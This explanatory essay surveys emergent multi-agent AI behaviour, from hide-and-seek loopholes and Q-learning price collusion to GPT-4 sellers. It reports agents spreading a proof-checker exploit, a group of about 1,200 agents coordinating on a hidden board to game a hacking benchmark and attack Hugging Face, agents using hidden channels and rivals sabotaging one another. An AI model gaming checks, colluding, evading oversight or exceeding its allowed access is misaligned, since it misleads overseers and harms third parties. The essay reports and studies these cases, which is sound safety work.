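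For some learning methods, there are proofs that a single program in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best actions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, point out that no such general guarantee exists when several programs learn together. Their behaviour may never stabilise, and if it does, each program may still be choosing worse actions than it could, so researchers have to run the programs to find out what happens.

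### Hide-and-seek

In work at the AI company OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had simulated agents play hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an area with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. An agent could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team couldn't shift it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers were frozen for the first 96. After that, the hiders gained a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers scored the reverse. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. They earned no points directly for using boxes or ramps.

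Every agent ran a copy of the same neural network, with 1.6 million adjustable numbers, but acted only on what it could sense or remember itself. New strategies appeared in this order (the last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*):

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| from the start | seekers chase, hiders run away |
| 25 million | hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock them |
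| 100 million | seekers push a ramp against the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | seekers ride on top of boxes to the fort |
| 458 million | hiders lock all the boxes before building |

A fort that was safe after 90 million games was no longer safe after 105 million, even if the hiders built it the same way.

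Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy to be the last, and no new one appeared for about 270 million games. Then the seekers began "box surfing". They brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. This worked because agents in the simulation moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they weren't touching the floor. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it, which nobody could do on a real crate. The loophole was in the simulator's hand-written code, so a programmer who thought to check whether an agent could move a box while standing on it could have found the answer there much more easily than in the 1.6 million learned numbers.

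The agents found other loopholes. According to Packt Hub, which repeats a list by OpenAI, hiders exploited the simulated contact forces to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

In a variant of the game, the seekers scored by eating food pellets and the hiders had to protect the food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but they instead used the preparation phase to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box without getting in the way. This is group behaviour, whereas box surfing is done by a single seeker. Even so, box surfing became worth learning only because the hiders had locked the ramps.

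A smaller test could easily have missed all this. If the researchers had stopped after 300 million games, they would have reported only four strategies. In an area without walls, with one hider and one seeker, only two appeared, regardless of how the boxes varied. When the learning method used smaller batches of experience for each adjustment, training never reached the fourth strategy. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, questioned in Quanta Magazine whether the result was surprising after similar successes in video games. But box surfing contradicted the expectations the researchers had stated.

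### Two programs that set prices

Calvano and colleagues used a much simpler kind of learner, in which they could inspect every number. Two simulated firms sell similar products, and each firm has a program that sets its price. In each period, the programs simultaneously choose from the same 15 prices. A formula then calculates each firm's sales, assuming that customers tend to prefer the cheaper product and that some buy neither. Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, 3,375 entries in all. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price *a* in situation *s*.

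The method, *Q-learning*, corrects one entry after each period. It adds the profit just earned to the highest entry in the row for the new situation, after multiplying that entry by a factor *δ* below 1 because later profits count for less. It then moves the old entry part of the way towards this sum:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next row)

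The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment. The other figures in this example are invented. Suppose the old entry is 10, the profit is 1, *δ* is 0.9 and the highest entry in the next row is 11. The sum is 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9, and the new entry is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 10.9 = 10.135.

A program that always chose the price with the highest entry would never learn how the other prices perform, so at first it chooses at random. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice fell to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. The researchers stopped a run when neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

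They measured the result on a scale from 0% to 100%. Zero is the profit at competitive prices, where neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. A hundred is the profit a single owner of both firms would make. The programs reached 85% on average, and between 70% and 90% with other settings for learning and random choice. The figure was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

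### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove *collusion*, which economists define as firms keeping prices up because rivals would retaliate against a cut. The programs might have failed to discover that cutting prices is profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists studies that trace high prices to too little random exploration or to the learning method itself.

Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both programs set prices from their tables again. In the next period, the other program cut its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged.

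After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This would not have happened if prices had simply drifted back to their usual level. Without memory, the programs could not respond to a cut, and they set almost competitive prices. Together, these results are strong evidence that retaliation kept prices high, at least in this simulated market.

Neither table contains an instruction to retaliate. Each program answers a rival's price cut with a low price because their training together left a low price with the highest entry in the relevant row. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of the collusion depended on the original pairing.

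### Is it too slow to matter?

With one typical choice of settings, the programs took 850,000 periods to settle. If firms changed prices every five minutes, that would be about eight years, during which they would often charge random prices. Critics have also argued that a rival could exploit such a program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 experiment, acknowledges that Q-learning is impractical for learning live in a real market. It also cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software called their algorithms self-learning.

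Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train them in a simulation first. In the experiment with new partners, most of what a program had learned about coordinating didn't carry over, which limits the second reply. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, with somewhat lower profits. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

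Evidence from real shops is harder to interpret. Assad and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that where two German petrol stations shared a local market, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that interaction between the two stations' software raised margins, since software that was merely better at finding a profitable price should have helped a lone adopter too. The rise took a couple of years, which fits slow learning. However, firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and two hand-written rules that match a rival's price could have a similar effect.

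There may also be less collusion in practice. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), simulated sellers colluded less when the timing of their price changes was partly random, and more when they could detect and react to a rival's current price. Random timing helps here, as it does in the doorway and router examples.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training period because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market and ran it for only 300 periods. Each copy received its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding or retaliating. The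 copies could communicate only through their prices.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version stressed profit again, and the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first led to clearly higher prices than the second, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, models given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more. A merchant could choose between two such sentences without suspecting that the choice affects what customers pay.

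To find out why, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in finished runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 such trials, the next price was about 5% of the monopoly markup higher than in the original run. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which might have raised the price by itself. But sentences about undercutting the competitor, inserted the same way, lowered the price by about as much, so the wording evidently mattered.

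The paper's August 2026 revision finds the same pattern with GPT-5.2. It also cites new evidence that firms that adopted AI pricing have raised their markups faster, though this could have causes other than collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the models chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them. All these experimental markets are much simpler than real ones, so they show that such collusion is possible and appears quickly, but not how common it is.

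### What an engineer can still do

Reading the controller does little to explain its behaviour, even when all of it is open to inspection. Calvano and colleagues could look up what each program would do in every situation, but they found no simple description of its strategy. The strength of the retaliation varied erratically with the prices, and averaging over many runs hid the pattern. An engineer cannot look up a language model's rule, and asking the model isn't reliable either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion if it helped to set prices, and it answered that it would not.

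Gauci's team could try every possible rule for robots with four wheel speeds, but that is impossible for these pricing agents. There are 15²²⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁶⁴, ways to assign one of 15 prices to each of 225 situations. It is easy, however, to exhaustively check one pair of agents that has finished learning. With learning switched off, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so a computer can follow all 225. In 92% of runs, every situation led back to the usual prices. This is small-scale model checking, and it works only because the tables are small and no longer change.

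Simulation is still useful if it includes the training as well as the finished agents. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a model of its industry, which they could never do with a human manager. Researchers can also rerun a simulated market from any point with one thing changed, as Fish and colleagues did. But flaws in the simulator matter more for a learning agent than for a hand-written program, because training rewards the agent for exploiting any flaw that raises its score. For example, a robot that had learned box surfing in simulation could not do it on a real floor.

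The result of such a test also goes out of date if the programs keep learning. An authority that examined one of Calvano's new pairs at the start would have found prices close to the competitive level. Tens of thousands of periods later, the same programs would have been colluding again, although nobody had changed their code.

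## Groups of language-model agents, 2023–2026

Two copies of a language model can settle on high prices even when each sees only the other's prices. Larger groups can settle on a shared name for something, and researchers have tracked that process almost choice by choice.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of the same language model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings, including what it and its partner chose. Its instructions were to collect as many points as it could. They did not mention a group, so nothing it read suggested that it had more than one partner.

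With each of the four models the researchers tested, the whole group ended up naming the same letter, although two agents choosing at random would match only once in ten meetings. Three of the models needed at most about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds, though a round includes more meetings when the group is larger.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 model repeats its letter more than 99% of the time after a match and switches to its partner's letter about 97% of the time after a mismatch. Two agents alone would do badly with this rule. After a mismatch, each would usually adopt the other's letter, so at the measured rates they would match on the next try only about 5% of the time. In a group of 24, however, an agent usually meets a different partner next. If slightly more agents are using M, those with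 M match more often and keep it, while those with Q fail more often and switch. This positive feedback continues until everyone uses M. The agreement is emergent in the sense used here, because it needs several agents and nobody instructs them to reach it.

Some letters win more often than chance would predict. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their groups always settled on A because each agent preferred A from the start. A bias also appeared where single agents seemed to have none. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. It chose M 48.7% of the time at the second meeting and 56.3% at the third.

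By then, the agents were treating mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, returned to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent returned to Q only 45% of the time. Feedback then turned this small advantage for M into a general tendency for groups to settle on it.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise even when agents show no bias individually. Individual agents do show no bias when their memory is empty, but each one has the lopsided reaction to two failures, and the group only supplies the histories that trigger it.

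The researchers also tested whether a group could be made to abandon a letter it had settled on. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. The 2% was one agent in a group of 48, whose members remembered only three meetings instead of five. The 67% was 16 agents in a group of 24, a majority. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

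These thresholds also depend on how much time is allowed for a change. For three of the four models, the researchers counted a change only if it happened within 30 rounds. In all these groups, every agent ran the same model, met partners at random and earned points for agreeing, which makes agreement much easier than in most offices.

### A cheat in the library

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case study in which agents copied one another without being rewarded for it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, describes the study in detail in the newsletter *Import AI 472*. The researchers asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system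 automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions warned that any attempt to bypass the check would be detected and earn no credit.

The agents collaborated but also competed with each other. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that each problem went permanently to the first agent whose proof the system accepted.

In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent got stuck and found a flaw in the checker that let it redefine the symbols in a conjecture, making the statement trivially true without changing its wording. The group "solved" the other 34 problems in the next 27 minutes, about twice as fast as before, even though honest attempts at them had failed.

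The cheat spread mainly by stigmergy, since agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs there. Later, agents also passed it on in messages. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Because there were 100 agents, the percentages are also head counts:

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5% | hesitated or refused, then used it |
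| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | went on working until no problems were left |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 24 opposed it. Nobody knows what the other 62 would have done, because the problems ran out before they noticed it.

In their written reasoning, the converts gave two grounds for switching to cheating. Some had seen false proofs enter the library without consequences and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Others had lost problems to cheating agents while still working on real proofs. Both reasons grew stronger each time cheating succeeded, so the feedback was again positive.

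One whistleblower checked the library, alerted three other agents privately and announced in its journal that it would prove nothing more until the cheating stopped. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left. Several whistleblowers proposed repairs to the checker, and so did some of the cheaters. None of this had any effect during the run, because the agents could not remove a false proof from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, and nobody was reading the complaints channel.

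The 27 minutes and the 37 honest proofs come from a single run. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so the cheating was probably not a fluke. The exact shares are less certain because they come from one model and one kind of task. They might have been quite different if the first agent had found the flaw ten minutes later or the whistleblowers had posted earlier.

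### Why the warnings came too late

Controlled experiments by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, help explain why the whistleblowers failed. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When copies of this model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

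Vaid also had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat. Of the agents that read it, 20% cheated when the record showed the cheat but not whether it had passed, and 82% cheated when the record marked it as accepted. DeepMind's whistleblowers always faced the second situation, because a proof entered the library only after the system had accepted it. The comparison is inexact, because Vaid's agents used different models and did different work, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But the result suggests that a faster or better-worded protest would still have failed with many of DeepMind's agents.

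The record shows agents how to cheat as well as what is allowed, so rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from using it. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still used it.

The DeepMind researchers do not think repairing the checker is enough, because agents would keep finding new flaws. They draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. The Indian Express quotes their call for "graduated sanctioning and collective-choice rules", meaning penalties that increase with repeated offences and a say for participants in the rules they must follow.

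The case study did not try these measures, but one of Vaid's experiments comes close to testing a sanction. Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so a single notice helped, but most agents still cheated when they could see the working code. Deleting the cheat might do more, though Vaid leaves that for future research.

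The researchers also want agents to have official channels that people can monitor. They argue that the whistleblowers detected the fraud through the same library and messages that spread it, and that agents without official channels build hidden ones. Clark describes how, in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. The agents were allowed to read the internet but not write on it, and they used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. This example supports the claim that isolated agents may find ways to talk, but it does not show that agents with a good official channel would never use another.

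### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

A month later, a much larger group formed among agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart. The company was testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a *flag*. The ExploitGym paper estimates that, contrary to the design, 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

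Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents given impossible exercises had started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in shared infrastructure, and on the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

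Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the exercise. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that another program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had no such program, yet hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive one. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so none could tell the others that its flag had passed.

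Agents took on roles in this work. The agent that had started the board was running low on its computing budget. It handed its notes to a new agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the new agent became a coordinator. While active, the coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents.

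The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents near the end of their budgets and asked them to run risky experiments. The results might help everyone, but the volunteer would probably fail its own exercise. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment, another agent urged it to "please honor commit". The volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead.

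The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a plan, and they named an owner for each shared item. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It found a precedent, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work so well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead.

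A convention that failed at first could spread when a second agent tried it. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody left a message there. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently without knowing of the first. Other agents then began to use mailboxes, and one wrote that it was adopting "this new convention".

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of the attempt to cheat the scoring. The agents were looking there for information about how the scoring program worked. On 11 July, after one agent reported an early success, the share of active agents taking part rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 joined in all. Early the next day, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity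 then fell sharply.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their account of the investigation may contain errors. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Nearly all the others ran an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question. The AI assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators cannot rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. They also misread things themselves. Until their third visit, they thought PHASEONE, part of the coordinator's name, was a stage of a project.

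Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

### How much of this was emergent

The coordinator, the recruiters and the rules about holds and vetoes were emergent, because they make sense only in a group and OpenAI had not asked for them. The investigators also judge that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The search for cheats was not emergent, because an agent with an impossible exercise can look for a way round it by itself. Thousands may do so at once for the same reason that Waymo's cars all asked for help at dark traffic lights.

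The group had some central control once the coordinator was handing out work, but the agents had arrived at that arrangement themselves. The coordinator's orders also do not explain the rush to attack Hugging Face. It sent some assignments for the attack but was not one of the main leaders. An AI assistant analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check the assistant's labels in detail.

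Training makes the case less clear. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards. If those boards helped them score higher, training may have strengthened the habit of looking for a board and acting on the requests posted there. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. A habit that each agent learned separately in training is not emergent, even if nobody intended it. Such a habit could explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but hardly why a particular newcomer became coordinator or why the group turned to Hugging Face on 11 July.

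Vaid's experiments separate more cleanly what agents do alone from what they do because of others. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid calls this spontaneous emergence, but traces it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Single agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. By the definition used here, the first-round cheating was not emergent, because the sentence produced it without any interaction between agents.

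The spread of cheating between agents was emergent. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depended on the task.

The DeepMind run showed a similar mix of individual and group behaviour. One agent discovered the flaw alone after getting stuck, and a single agent with no library might have done the same. The other cheaters learned the trick from the library or from messages, and some gave in only because others were already winning with it.

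### Why so few agents objected

In DeepMind's run, 24 of 100 agents protested. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found that one agent refused outright to join the attack, and that between three and six considered telling a human what the group was doing, but none did. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

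Part of the gap comes from who was counted. DeepMind's figure covers every agent in the run, while the OpenAI figures cover only agents that had found the board, most of them while looking for a way to cheat. Agents that worked honestly on a solvable exercise would mostly never have seen the board, so they had no occasion to object. This cannot account for the whole difference, because protesters outnumbered cheaters among the DeepMind agents that knew about the cheat, while more than 90% of the OpenAI agents on the board during the attack took part in it.

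The two groups also had different incentives. In DeepMind's run, every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents, so an agent that protested was often defending its own work. The OpenAI agents had separate exercises, and a trick that one found could help all the others. Many of them had no honest way to succeed. Vaid found some evidence that the lack of an honest option matters. When agents saw six honest teammates fail, 14% cheated, although nobody had shown them a cheat, compared with none when the record was empty.

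DeepMind had told its agents where to send bug reports and grievances, but the OpenAI agents had no obvious place to send them. One recognised a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. None of the agents that mentioned the difficulty of reporting then looked for a way to do it, even though the same group was working hard to find ways into other systems.

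Both groups had a rule against cheating, so the rule cannot explain the difference. DeepMind's agents had a warning that cheats would be caught. Under ExploitGym's instructions, the OpenAI agents would fail if they used any weakness other than the specified one. The DeepMind agents that took up cheating decided that the threat was empty, while the OpenAI agents took theirs seriously and so tried to deceive the checker.

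The models themselves may explain much of the rest. Vaid showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat in 84 trials, and every time it reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may change with the task. Training to collaborate could also have made the OpenAI agents less willing to object, though nobody has tested this. The incident and the case study differed in the model, the incentives and the complaints channel, so comparing them cannot show which mattered most.

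Some OpenAI agents objected, but they raised their objections with one another. During the attack, one agent found that it could send email and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset, but first it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it amounted to manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. Both continued to take part in the attack.

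## Whether tests of one agent tell us about the group

In Vaid's experiments, copies of GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated when working alone, but nearly all cheated in teams after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Developers mostly test their models one agent at a time, so it matters whether good behaviour is compositional, meaning that a group of well-behaved agents is sure to behave well.

Some properties are compositional, meaning that we can work out whether a group has them from facts about each member. If each of twenty robots weighs less than 30 kilograms, together they weigh less than 600. Getting through a doorway is not compositional, because, as with the two delivery robots, robots that can each get through alone may fail when they try at the same time.

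In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of AI agents might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson, who like Hammond works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes this warning in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) and argues that it has come true. One of his examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other copies of Claude, which carried them out. The poisoned drink in Asimov's *The Naked Sun* involves the same trick. The campaign wasn't emergent, because people planned it.

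Tests of one agent also can't show whether agents will fail together. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision in 1% of tests, and a company runs 100 copies. If the copies err independently, the chance that ten or more err at once is less than one in a million. If they all react alike to the same situation, all 100 err together 1% of the time.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives reasons to expect the second pattern, at least in part. When 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and many wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A single agent sending requests at that rate might have caused no trouble.

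### Two agents that each accept correction

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. In its example, a company is considering two advertising campaigns. Each campaign has its own agent, which can launch the campaign without asking, ask the human manager, or scrap it.

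With only one campaign, the agent is unsure how much profit it would bring. Its estimates average 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true figure and usually makes the right choice, so asking avoids many losses but sometimes means rejecting a good campaign. The agent expects a profit of 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. In general, it asks if its average estimate lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures how erratic the manager is. Here both are 1, so the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

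If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The table gives the profit that each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

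Suppose both agents intend to ask the manager. Agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching its campaign and 0.39 from asking, so it launches. Agent 2 now does better by launching too, because if it asks, the manager might run only agent 1's campaign. Agent 1 then expects to lose 0.10, but it would expect to lose 0.18 if it went back to asking. Both agents therefore launch without asking.

Whether corrigible agents form a corrigible group depends on how their profits combine. If the profits added up, the other campaign would add the same amount to each of an agent's options and could not affect its choice, so corrigible agents would form corrigible groups of any size. But a small bonus for running both campaigns is enough to change this. An agent that expects 0.4 from its campaign asks when it is alone. If the other agent is launching and the bonus is 0.15, the first agent's launch is worth 0.55,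 which is over the limit, so it launches without asking.

The margins in the example are tiny, although Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining profits. Their agents also choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and keep opposite opinions even though each knows exactly what the other believes. Two language models could discuss the campaigns first, which might lead them both to ask or might help them agree to bypass the manager.

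In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system waits for human approval if it expects the other to wait, and acts if it expects the other to act. They count this pair as incorrigible because it could end up acting without approval, though it could equally well end up waiting. So the proofs rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often real agents would fail.

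### Teams of consultants

Experiments with real models give some evidence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 jobs to single copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. Ten of the jobs were consulting projects modelled on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One asked for ways to raise a regional bank's profits, and was based on a real lender that had raised its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two jobs were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

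On average, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. In the consulting projects, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but leaving out refusals only narrowed the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

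The transcripts suggest how this happened. An agent that only made financial projections tended not to consider who might get hurt, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole project. Some team members raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. As a result, the final proposal came mostly from agents that had not objected, although nobody had programmed the teams to filter out objections.

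The best evidence for the opposing view, that better training of individual models removes most group failures, comes from the same paper. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. These are the differences in ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Job | Team's deficit, Opus 4.1 | Team's deficit, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
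| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.213 |

The deficit almost disappeared in two of the three settings. It persisted for news recommendations, but even there a team running the newer model scored higher than a single agent running the older one, because the newer model raised the scores of both teams and single agents by more than the deficit.

However, tests of single agents would not have revealed most of this progress. In consulting, the single agent's score rose by only 0.066, while the team's rose by about 0.5. Single agents clearly improved in only one setting, which was also the only one where the deficit stayed the same. With two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, the researchers found no consistent difference between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics either way, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in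 the right format.

### Where newer models do better

Ability may be easier than ethics to predict from single agents. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, separate agents that could not communicate each searched an assigned part of the code. The 45 agents, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), or about one flaw per 102,000 tokens. The separate agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about one per 310,000.

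The communicating agents seem three times as efficient, but about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had confined the separate agents to that code. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. A developer could therefore have used the separate agents' results to estimate roughly how many flaws a group would find there. Predicting which flaws would have been much harder, because the two methods found only 12 of the same ones. Anderson also argues that a real attack benefits more from coordination, because attackers may need to combine weaknesses from different places.

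Newer models also handle conflict better. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three programming languages, without telling any of them about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, for example by locking accounts or running scripts that kept shutting down a rival's program. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out.

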